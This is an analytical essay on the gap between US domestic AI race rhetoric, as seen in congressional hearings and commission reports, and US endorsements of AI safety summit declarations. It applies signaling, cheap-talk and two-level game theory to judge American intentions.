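# American AI race rhetoric at home and United States diplomacy at AI safety summits

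## Where American officials speak about AI, and to whom

In its *2024 Report to Congress*, released on November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged lawmakers to fund a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks. The next day, TIME reported, the Commerce and State Departments hosted other governments' AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI models, in San Francisco to discuss how to manage AI's risks.

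American politicians, officials and companies speak about AI to audiences at home and abroad, and the messages have often differed. At home, many of them describe a contest with China that the United States must win. Abroad, American delegates have attended four AI summits since 2023 and endorsed a joint statement at three of them. But the speakers were seldom the same people. In November 2024, the commission reported to Congress while the two departments worked for President Joe Biden, and neither side needed the other's approval. Knowing who was speaking and what they had the power to promise helps in judging whether the United States contradicted itself.

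### Who can make a promise for the United States

The president, or someone acting for the president, negotiates with other governments. The legal force of the result depends on its form. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress, distinguishes three forms. A treaty binds the country once two thirds of the Senate has consented and the president has ratified it. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president concludes it without that Senate vote, sometimes with the backing of an ordinary act of Congress. A non-binding instrument creates no legal duty, but governments still use such instruments for serious matters, as 35 countries did in the Helsinki Accords of 1975, when they made promises about borders and human rights during the Cold War.

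A vice president, cabinet secretary or White House adviser at a summit speaks for the president. JD Vance did so in Paris in 2025, and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, did so in New Delhi in 2026. The executive branch claims the power to endorse non-binding texts without asking Congress. Members of Congress have resisted that claim for decades, most sharply over military promises, and in 1969 the Senate resolved that a national commitment requires action by both branches. The resolution had no legal force. Since September 2023, two months before the first AI summit, a law has required the secretary of state to send congressional leaders a monthly list, with texts, of non-binding instruments likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, but it does not give Congress a vote on them.

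Members of Congress can't negotiate with Beijing or London, but only Congress can pass laws and appropriate money. Mulligan notes that lower courts have held that even a treaty cannot draw funds from the Treasury without an act of Congress. If an American delegation promises abroad that the government will test more AI models, Congress decides whether to fund the testing. A senator's speech, a committee hearing and a chairman's press release commit nobody to anything. Their first audience is voters and colleagues, though foreign diplomats can read them too.

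The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has less power than its name suggests. Congress created it in 2000 "to monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on what economic ties with China mean for national security. Its 12 members unanimously approved the 2024 report and sent it to the leaders of both chambers with 32 recommendations, the first of which was to race to AGI. Members hold hearings and travel (a delegation met Taiwan's president that year), but they cannot spend public money on AI or sign an agreement for the country. When Axios (2025) asked what the AGI project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken pictured contracts with AI companies and added that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch." Because its mandate is to study China, the commission will also tend to connect whatever it studies to China. Its report shows fairly well what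 a bipartisan group of advisers thought, but it is poor evidence of the government's intentions.

Companies can make promises only about their own conduct. *Safety Testing* (2023), a UK government statement from a session on the second day of the Bletchley summit, lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union separately from ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that companies there also made their own voluntary commitments alongside the governments' declaration. A chief executive who warns senators about China speaks for one firm, which may gain from what the senators do next.

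### Four summits and a change of president

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit, and the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers to "future international AI Safety Summits." No later host has kept "Safety" in the title. South Korea, with Britain as co-chair, held the AI Seoul Summit six months later. In the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and said they looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France.

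By May 2024, months before the American election, the title of France's summit no longer included the word "safety". Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, took "action" to mean the adoption of AI. India moved further in that direction with its AI Impact Summit. It drew about 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. These dates make it hard to attribute the summits' turn away from safety to Donald Trump alone.

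Nolan put the number of New Delhi endorsers at 88 countries and international organizations, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) put it at 89 countries and the EU. Late endorsements may explain the difference.

| Summit | Host and dates | Endorsers of the main text | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
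| AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom, Bletchley Park, November 1–2, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | UK government |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea with the United Kingdom, May 21–22, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Yes, both | Neither | Australian government |
| AI Action Summit | France with India, Paris, February 10–11, 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | Yes | CSIS |
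| AI Impact Summit | India, New Delhi, February 16–21, 2026 | About 90 countries and organizations | Yes | Yes | Global Government Forum; Brookings |

Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

The Biden administration endorsed the summit texts at Bletchley and Seoul. The Trump administration, which took office on January 20, 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, declined to endorse the text there but endorsed the one in New Delhi a year later. A change of message between Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025 may reflect only the change of president, and it is weak evidence that either president was insincere. Paris and New Delhi make a better comparison because the same administration made both decisions.

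A summit declaration is a political statement with no legal force, and a government that endorses one commits to very little. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "resolve," "affirm" and "encourage," and they qualify their intentions with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times. They put no limit on any model and pledge no money. They do agree on an agenda of identifying risks of shared concern and building policies in each country to address them, while "recognising our approaches may differ."

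As Mulligan explains, State Department rules generally presume that an international agreement is binding unless the text provides otherwise, and the Bletchley Declaration has no such clause. But the same rules also consider a document's form and how specific its provisions are, and the Declaration has almost no provisions specific enough to violate. Later drafters and officials were more explicit. In the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), officials asked member states to approve the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument, and Brookings found references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks in the New Delhi text. A government that ignores a statement it endorsed risks embarrassment, and critics can quote the statement against it.

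### What people mean by a race

The governments at Bletchley built their agenda around the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Ministers in Seoul addressed the same risks in the safety section of a broader statement. The Bletchley definition covered models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models," and some narrower systems that could do similar harm. Because that standard rises as models improve, the models that worried delegates in November 2023 now fall far below it.

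Advocates of an AI race usually mean a race to AGI, but they don't all define AGI the same way. The commission defined it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and then, in the same sentence, as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much stricter standard. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require only that AGI perform most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent people do. They reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that. They also note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived, which would mean the race to it is over.

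Race language presents AI development as a contest between countries that one side wins and the other loses. Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is a clear example. Such language combines three claims that a speaker could hold separately: that rivals are competing, that one of them can win decisively, and that safety measures would make a country lose its lead.

Few people would deny that American and Chinese developers compete, but whether China is racing to AGI is disputed. Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed." Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. According to a harsher passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction, and the actual race to AGI is between companies, most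 of them headquartered in the United States. The passage adds that many of the story's promoters stand to benefit from it, which is a reason for suspicion but does not make the story false.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify the finish line of an AI race as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. The reasoning is that AGI would automate most labor, including research, so the country that controlled it would pull ahead economically and technologically, then turn that lead into military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would allow complete domination. Without a decisive advantage, they argue, the word "race" loses much of its meaning, because the country in second place can keep going and catch up, and for this reason there is no GDP race. Much talk of winning does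 not depend on domination, as when Kratsios told governments in New Delhi that the "gold standard in AI is made in America" to sell them chips and services.

Put a determined rival and a decisive prize together, however, and racing looks hard to avoid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this logic, which they go on to criticize, as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
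|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 for each | 0 for the country, 4 for the rival |
| Country races | 4 for the country, 0 for the rival | 2 for each |

The country gains by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. But suppose second place were tolerable, and a country that held back while its rival raced got 2.5 instead of 0. It would then do better to hold back against a racing rival, and the argument that it has no choice would fail. The dilemma also assumes that a country can know roughly where it stands, which is doubtful with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as one counts planes or missiles.

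The belief that safety measures would lose a country its lead in the AI race becomes an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that, because outrunning the adversary matters most, a government should constrain its own developers as little as possible. Senator Ted Cruz expressed this view when announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race," saying that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Rendall and colleagues agree that racing countries would be tempted to cut corners on safety, but treat that as a reason not to race.

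This belief, more than the other two, puts race language at odds with the summit declarations. An official can think that China is competing hard, and even that AGI would settle the contest, and still want to share methods for testing models with other governments. An official who thinks that any safety measure loses time has a reason to stay away. How strong that reason is depends on the measure. Cruz was objecting to regulation, and the governments at Bletchley had themselves recognized the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to it. A shared method for checking whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would slow a company far less than a licensing law.

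## What conflicting messages can reveal about intent

An American official who believes that any safety measure loses time in the AI race can skip an AI summit, or attend, endorse the text and then ignore it. Foreign governments cannot observe this belief. They can only infer it from what American officials say and do, and they know that officials tailor their words to their audience.

A signal is a statement or act from which others infer a government's intentions. To judge a signal, an observer has to compare how likely it is to come from a government that has the stated intention and from one that doesn't. If both are equally likely to send it, the observer learns nothing from it about intent.

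### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending or by going back on. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) traces the theory to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that cheap talk can be more precise when the speaker and the listener have closer interests. Two governments that both fear terrorists using AI to design a pathogen can therefore tell each other a good deal through cheap talk. But if each mainly wants the other to slow down first, each will promise restraint whatever it plans, so neither should give the other's promise much weight.

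Politicians also make public gestures at home that require no sacrifice and change nothing, such as campaign statements and the cosponsoring of bills. In *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, Foster (2020) examines how a politician may use these gestures to show a group of supporters that they want the same things, although Foster grants that it seems doubtful at first that such gestures could show this credibly. A senator's speech about beating China is such a gesture unless a bill or a budget follows it.

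A costly signal is a statement or act whose consequences would deter a government that lacked the stated intention. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that would hurt them to break later, usually because of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public commitment. Leaders sink costs when they spend resources up front, for example by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands carries a greater risk of war.

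Leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers a partial answer. Mobilizing troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because the government pays for the troops whatever happens and becomes more likely to win a war. Bluffing is possible again in a model with both effects, so an observer can't treat heavy spending as proof of sincerity.

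### Four ways to pay for a signal

Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the government incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct changes that cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two differences make four combinations, and added installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. The last column of the table comes from Quek's experiments on threats of war.

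| Mechanism | When the government pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | AI example from CSET | Credibility (0 to 6) when the signal costs 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A vote in a multilateral body | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
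| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: it can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Reducible costs, the least familiar of these, are paid immediately but partly offset if the sender later follows through. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters would reduce its losses in a war, so building them makes its threat to fight more believable. Interpretable models could work in a similar way, because a developer that pays for them now recovers more of the money if it later submits to serious safety checks.

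Most real acts combine several mechanisms. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad, Quek notes, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. An AI safety institute likewise has a founding cost and then an annual budget. A government can stop paying installments, which makes them less convincing unless something else commits it to keep paying.

For the experiments, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that X's signal had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Then they rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. A cost of 2 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0 with only one of the four mechanisms, reducible costs. One explanation, which Quek takes from Fearon, is that a half-hearted signal suggests that the sender can't bear the cost of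 a full one.

The participants were ordinary Americans judging threats between imaginary countries, so the pattern may not apply to Chinese officials judging an American promise about AI. If it does, adding a small penalty to a summit declaration would add little to its credibility.

CSET counts public policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as ways of tying hands, which would cover endorsing a summit declaration. But a declaration ties a government's hands only if somebody will punish it for breaking its word, and the punishment may be no more than some embarrassment. Race language can bind a president more tightly, because a president who has told voters that America must win may face a severe backlash at home for accepting limits, while few voters will remember what a minister endorsed at Bletchley.

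Governments also face consequences they didn't plan for. CSET warns that American statements linking AI to human rights and privacy could expose the country to charges of hypocrisy. It adds that a government's signals can reinforce or contradict one another, and its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes paired government and company messages as a powerful source of costly signals. By the same reasoning, a company that talks about winning while its government talks about shared risk probably weakens the government's message.

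### Why restraint is hard to prove

Fearon was writing about leaders who want to prove that they will fight, which is easier than proving that they will hold back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts Fearon's game to a United States that might build AI able to outperform people at most or all mental tasks, and gain a decisive strategic advantage from it. A rival who feared this might attack first. The paper defines restraint narrowly, as not using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, so a country could race as fast as possible and still be restrained in this sense.

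In the game, the American government knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival doesn't. The government sends a signal, and the rival either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

A hypothetical example shows why sunk costs fail to signal good intentions here. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would spend 3 on the signal. Once it has its advantage, an aggressive government gets 7 by exploiting it (10 minus the 3 already spent) and −3 by holding back, so it exploits it. A more expensive signal doesn't help, because an aggressive government expects dominance afterwards and would match any sum that a restrained one would pay to avoid being attacked. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

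If the government instead loses the 3 only when it breaks its promise, it still breaks it, because it gets 7 by doing so and 0 by keeping it. A penalty of 10 or more would stop it. But both kinds of government would then make the promise, and the rival would know what the United States was going to do but not what it wanted. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that scholars had often confused these two functions, commitment and signaling. Patell and Guest find an exception, in which an aggressive government refuses to make the promise because it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

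They add two complications. The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and other governments may have no way left to impose it. American voters also might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. The type shift problem is that a government's aims change, while signaling models usually assume they stay fixed. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

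Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. The United States could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. Patell and Guest concede that such schemes are far outside normal policy and that Washington is very unlikely to agree to them today.

If rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them, modest reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk but still see some value in them. When officials stress the same goals for years, foreign governments gain some evidence about American aims, and regular meetings keep that evidence current.

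They also warn that spending on technical safety work is weak evidence of restraint unless a public promise comes with it, because governments and companies want AI systems that behave as intended regardless of foreign policy. The same caution applies to budgets for testing models.

### When two audiences are listening

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) adds a second listener to the case discussed so far. The speaker can talk to each listener in private or to both in public. The speaker knows which of two things is true, and the listeners act on what they believe. A listener can trust the speaker only if the speaker would not gain by lying, whichever is true. In public, that depends on the speaker's combined gain or loss from both listeners.

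In another example with invented payoffs, a government is either willing or unwilling to restrain itself. It wants foreign governments to think it is willing, whatever the truth, so if they judge it correctly, it gains 2 when willing and loses 2 when unwilling. It wants its own voters to think it is racing, so if they judge it correctly, it loses 1 when willing and gains 3 when unwilling. In private, it would tell each audience what it wanted that audience to believe, so neither should believe it. In a public announcement to both, a willing government gains 2 − 1 = 1 from honesty and an unwilling one gains −2 + 3 = 1. The government does better by telling the truth in both cases, so both audiences can believe the announcement.

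Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and one of their examples is a politician who faces liberal and conservative constituents. They also describe one-sided discipline, in which a speaker has good reason to be honest with one audience, and that audience's presence keeps the speaker honest with the other.

A second audience can also make a message less truthful. Suppose instead that the government gains 2 whenever foreign negotiators judge it correctly, whether it is willing or not, perhaps because a misunderstanding could wreck the talks. In private, it would tell them the truth, and they could believe it. But suppose voters also punish restraint more severely, so that a willing government loses 3 instead of 1 when voters judge it correctly. Being honest in public would then give a willing government 2 − 3 = −1. It will talk like a government that is racing, and the foreign negotiators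 will learn nothing from what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They give the example of summit meetings, where making every negotiating statement public might leave "only vacuous posturing."

They proved that a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together, but this result depends on their model's simplicity. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) allowed for three types of speaker and found cases where talk was credible in private but not in public. In laboratory experiments for *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication with the first.

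American race speeches and summit declarations are both public, so when they conflict, they form one unclear message. The lack of clarity may be useful. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who wants to keep both candidates for a promotion and therefore doesn't say who will get it. A government that wants voters to support a race and foreign partners to keep cooperating has a similar reason to be vague, as long as both audiences give it the benefit of the doubt.

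### Negotiating at two tables

An audience at home can also block what a negotiator agrees to abroad. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game. Each national leader sits at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers, and an agreement has to satisfy the people at both. Putnam calls the domestic approval "ratification" and uses the word for any decision needed to endorse or implement a deal, even without a vote. In that sense, Congress ratifies a summit promise to test more AI models when it funds the tests.

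Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, and President Jimmy Carter agreed to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. Schmidt's speeches misrepresented his intentions. He publicly resisted the stimulus to the end but privately favored it, and he needed foreign pressure to get it past opponents in his own government.

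Tough talk at home can also strengthen a negotiator. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home a "win-set." A small win-set makes agreement less likely but lets a negotiator demand more. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. An American official discussing AI with Beijing could use congressional race language in the same way, even if the official privately disagreed with it.

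Putnam distinguishes between governments that choose to break a commitment (voluntary defection) and those that cannot win approval for it at home (involuntary defection). Outsiders often struggle to tell which has happened, since a negotiator can blame the legislature for the president's decision. For AI commitments, one check is whether the president asked Congress to fund them.

Putnam thought people at both tables would tolerate "some differences in rhetoric," but that "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't." In April 1979 Carter decided to phase out the price controls by October 1981. The governments kept nearly all their Bonn pledges.

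### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule combines such evidence into one estimate. A government is "willing" here if it would accept limits on its own AI development to reduce dangers that other countries share. An observer starts with a 0.40 chance that the government is willing. For each new piece of evidence, the observer multiplies the current chance that the government is willing by the probability that a willing government would produce that evidence. The observer then multiplies the chance that it is unwilling by the probability that an unwilling government would produce the same evidence. The first product divided by the sum of the two is the updated chance that the government is willing. All the numbers here are invented and are not estimates of American intentions.

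| Evidence | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | Calculation | New chance that the government is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit pledge | 0.9 | 0.7 | (0.40 × 0.9) ÷ (0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.7) = 0.36 ÷ 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Race language at home | 0.6 | 0.9 | (0.462 × 0.6) ÷ (0.462 × 0.6 + 0.538 × 0.9) = 0.277 ÷ 0.762 | 0.36 |
| Costly act | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.364 × 0.5) ÷ (0.364 × 0.5 + 0.636 × 0.1) = 0.182 ÷ 0.245 | 0.74 |

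The pledge raises the observer's estimate that the government is willing only a little, because most unwilling governments would make it too. Race language lowers the estimate by slightly more, since many willing governments also talk that way. Together, the two messages move it only from 0.40 to 0.36. The costly act is much stronger evidence because a willing government is five times as likely to perform it as an unwilling one. If the observer had looked for such an act and found none, the estimate would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.24.

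An act is evidence of intent only to the extent that it is more likely under one intent than another, and even an expensive act can be about equally likely under both. Controls on chip exports to China cost American companies sales, for example, but a government set on racing would be glad to impose them.

The calculation also assumes that, once we know whether a government is willing, one message doesn't make another more or less likely. This is often false in politics. If the observer hears five race speeches after the pledge and updates on each, the estimate falls to 0.10. But if all five speakers were repeating one talking point from the White House, the observer has counted a single decision five times, and the estimate should be 0.36.

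The pledge and the race speech may also be connected. A willing government might talk tough at home to protect itself while it makes the pledge. Even with the individual probabilities in the table unchanged, willing governments could combine the two messages as often as those probabilities allow, and unwilling governments as rarely as they allow. Both kinds would then send the pair 60 percent of the time, and the observer's estimate should stay at 0.40. If willing governments instead combined the messages as rarely as possible and unwilling ones as often as possible, willing governments would send the pair 50 percent of the time and unwilling ones 70 percent, and the estimate would drop to 0.32. The same two statements can therefore lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, depending on why the government made both.

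### Four explanations for a mismatch

The obvious explanation for conflicting messages is that officials are insincere, telling foreigners one thing and intending another. If this is right, we would expect the same people, or people under their orders, to send both messages. We would also expect their promises abroad to be vague, hard to check, and dropped once keeping them requires money or time. Evidence that they never tried to carry out a promise would count for more than evidence that they tried and failed, because a failed attempt could be involuntary defection.

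The messages may instead come from different speakers with different powers. Putnam argued that "state" should be a plural noun, "the state, they," because a government's leaders usually disagree. If so, race language should come mostly from legislators, commissioners and companies, while the officials who negotiate abroad should say much the same things at home as they do abroad. A speech by Vice President Vance is better evidence about the administration than a recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. This explanation fails if a president personally sends both messages.

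The two aims may also be compatible. A government can compete on capability and cooperate on specific dangers, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. An official who holds both aims could state them in the same speech. An insincere official could give that speech too, so only their conduct can separate the two explanations. If officials do hold both aims, the cooperation should be narrow and should continue as competition intensifies, even when it takes some effort. If a government turns down even easy cooperation against a danger it says it fears, this explanation looks weak.

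If a change of government explains the conflicting messages, the messages at home and abroad should both shift soon after the new president takes office, and each administration should be fairly consistent. This is the simplest form of the type shift problem. It gives foreign governments a reason to discount American promises even when they trust the people making them, because the next president may not keep those promises. But a change of government can't explain contradictory messages from a single administration.

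More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, a new president may bring a new message while Congress keeps talking as it did before.

In the invented example, a government with consistent messages is less likely to hold back than one with mixed messages. A government that uses race language at home and makes no summit pledge has a 0.13 chance of being willing to restrain itself, compared with 0.36 for one that sends the mixed message. The consistent government may be sincere about wanting to win, so an observer who assumes good intentions from its consistency is mistaking sincerity for willingness to show restraint.

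A government that gives every audience the same message may still be insincere. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, addressing two audiences at once can keep a speaker honest if the speaker is tempted to lie to them in opposite directions. But if voters like talk of an AI race, and the government also hopes that such talk will intimidate a rival or sell American chips to other countries, it has a reason to exaggerate to each audience and may exaggerate to all of them.

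## Race language in Congress and the Manhattan Project proposal

A senator can talk up an AI race without consequences, so a single speech is weak evidence of what the United States intends. A committee hearing is better evidence because the chairman gives it a title, the witnesses take questions from both parties, and somebody usually asks for a law or for money.

### A hearing called "Winning the AI Race"

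Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held such a hearing on May 8, 2025. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gives its purpose as examining how "removing regulatory barriers on the AI supply chain can accelerate innovation" and secure American dominance. That wording largely assumes that removing the barriers would help.

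The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), lists four witnesses: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the AI data center company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four were executives of companies that build AI or supply its computing power. The committee heard from no specialist on China and no researcher outside the industry.

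In his opening statement, Cruz said that the leading country in AI would shape the century's global order, and that America therefore "has to beat China." His facts about China took one sentence. Beijing had made AI central to its national strategy, aimed to lead the world by 2030 and was investing heavily in uses such as manufacturing and defense. He spent far longer on Europe and the Biden administration. The American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, he said, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, a difference he credited almost entirely to technology and shale. He held European regulation responsible for Europe's weakness in technology. (Shale, whatever its merits, is no evidence about how to regulate software.)

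The United States was therefore supposed to beat China by avoiding European-style regulation, but China's own rules don't fit this argument well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but still requires companies to file their algorithms with the government and undergo security assessments.

Cruz then asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race for AI" if America adopted "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process." Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," and the other three broadly agreed. Cruz's American example was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, which he said had been overwhelmingly defeated. In fact, the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it.

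Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, spoke next. He said he didn't think anybody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said "No." He thought some policy was good but had become more afraid that it could go too far. He had already told Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, that risk-based regulation made sense to him. These answers are consistent, since a company can oppose licensing and accept other rules, but someone who read only the exchange with Cruz would misunderstand Altman's position.

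The witnesses also sounded calmer about China than the hearing's title would suggest. All four thought the United States was ahead, though Altman said the lead was "not a huge amount of time" and Su warned that China could do a lot without the best chips. Cruz asked how much it mattered that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that unsettled financial markets that January. Altman said it was "not a huge deal." Su and Smith considered it more significant than that, but not a shock.

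Not everyone who spoke of a race had AGI in mind. Smith said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and noted that 78 percent of people live outside both the United States and China. When Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked whether that was the right way to see it, Altman said he wanted "the whole world on the U.S. stack," from the chips to the apps. Winning in this sense means outselling Chinese companies. Smith argued that even a contest for customers can have lasting winners, because countries that bought Huawei's telephone networks found them hard to replace. Microsoft and OpenAI would profit from those sales, and Altman admitted at one point to "talking my book a little bit."

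### What the senators wanted from the race

Senators of both parties used the AI race to argue for their own priorities. Among the Republicans, Ted Budd of North Carolina wanted faster permits for large energy projects. Bernie Moreno of Ohio complained about wind and solar power and praised the natural gas under Ohio and its neighbors. Dan Sullivan invited the witnesses to bring their data centers to Alaska, where he expected a new project to supply gas for a hundred years. Among the Democrats, Tammy Duckworth of Illinois called planned cuts at the national laboratories a "self-sabotaging attack," and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico said that cutting basic research would destroy the country's competitive advantage. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said she was "all for winning" but criticized the president's tariffs for making enemies of potential allies.

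Senators who want a gas project or a research budget have a reason to mention Beijing, however much or little they worry about it. This makes race language hard to read as a signal about China, though a Chinese diplomat could learn from the transcript which American projects have sponsors.

Some senators dissented. Schatz said, "We need to understand what we are racing for," and his own answer was American values. Edward Markey of Massachusetts objected to Altman's view that government should wait for problems and then respond quickly. Markey said people were already losing out on mortgages and jobs because of biased algorithms, and he promoted a bill that would make companies test algorithms for bias before releasing them.

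OpenAI had argued that American companies would lose their advantage to China unless the law let them train AI broadly on copyrighted work. In a written question, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, challenged Altman on whether the United States should therefore adopt an approach to intellectual property "more akin to that of China." Altman replied that the country should stand by its existing law, including fair use.

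Nobody at the hearing disputed that there was a race or that America should win it. In about three hours of testimony and questions, no senator asked the witnesses about the AI summits or about reaching an agreement with China. They came closest when discussing technical standards. In a written answer to Cantwell, Altman noted that countries were proposing various ways to manage the risks of frontier systems, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could harmonize them "to help American products get to new markets." At Bletchley, governments had presented such work as a response to shared danger. The two reasons are compatible, and a senator who cares only about exports could still vote for the work.

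Cruz ended by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other way for federal law to override state law. In his opening statement, he had praised a moratorium on internet taxes that Congress enacted in 1998. He said it was for ten years, but the original law ran for three and Congress later extended it. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but said a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me," and the other witnesses were also favorable. Two weeks later, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the country would lose the AI arms race to China.

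### How the questions had changed since 2023

Altman had last testified to Congress on May 16, 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The transcript's full title, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023), presupposed an answer, as Cruz's title did. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, began by playing remarks in an AI imitation of his voice, which warned about "what happens when technology outpaces regulation."

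The law firm Akin Gump (2023) reported in a memorandum on the hearing that the witnesses argued for licensing and transparency requirements, while members called for a federal agency and international standards. The subcommittee held another hearing that July, and *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, described "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI.

A license is a form of prior approval, so in 2023 Altman was one of a group of witnesses who backed something close to what he called disastrous in 2025. He explained to Schatz that he had learned more about how the world works. His audience had also changed. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, described the lawmakers at the 2025 hearing as largely friendly and deferential.

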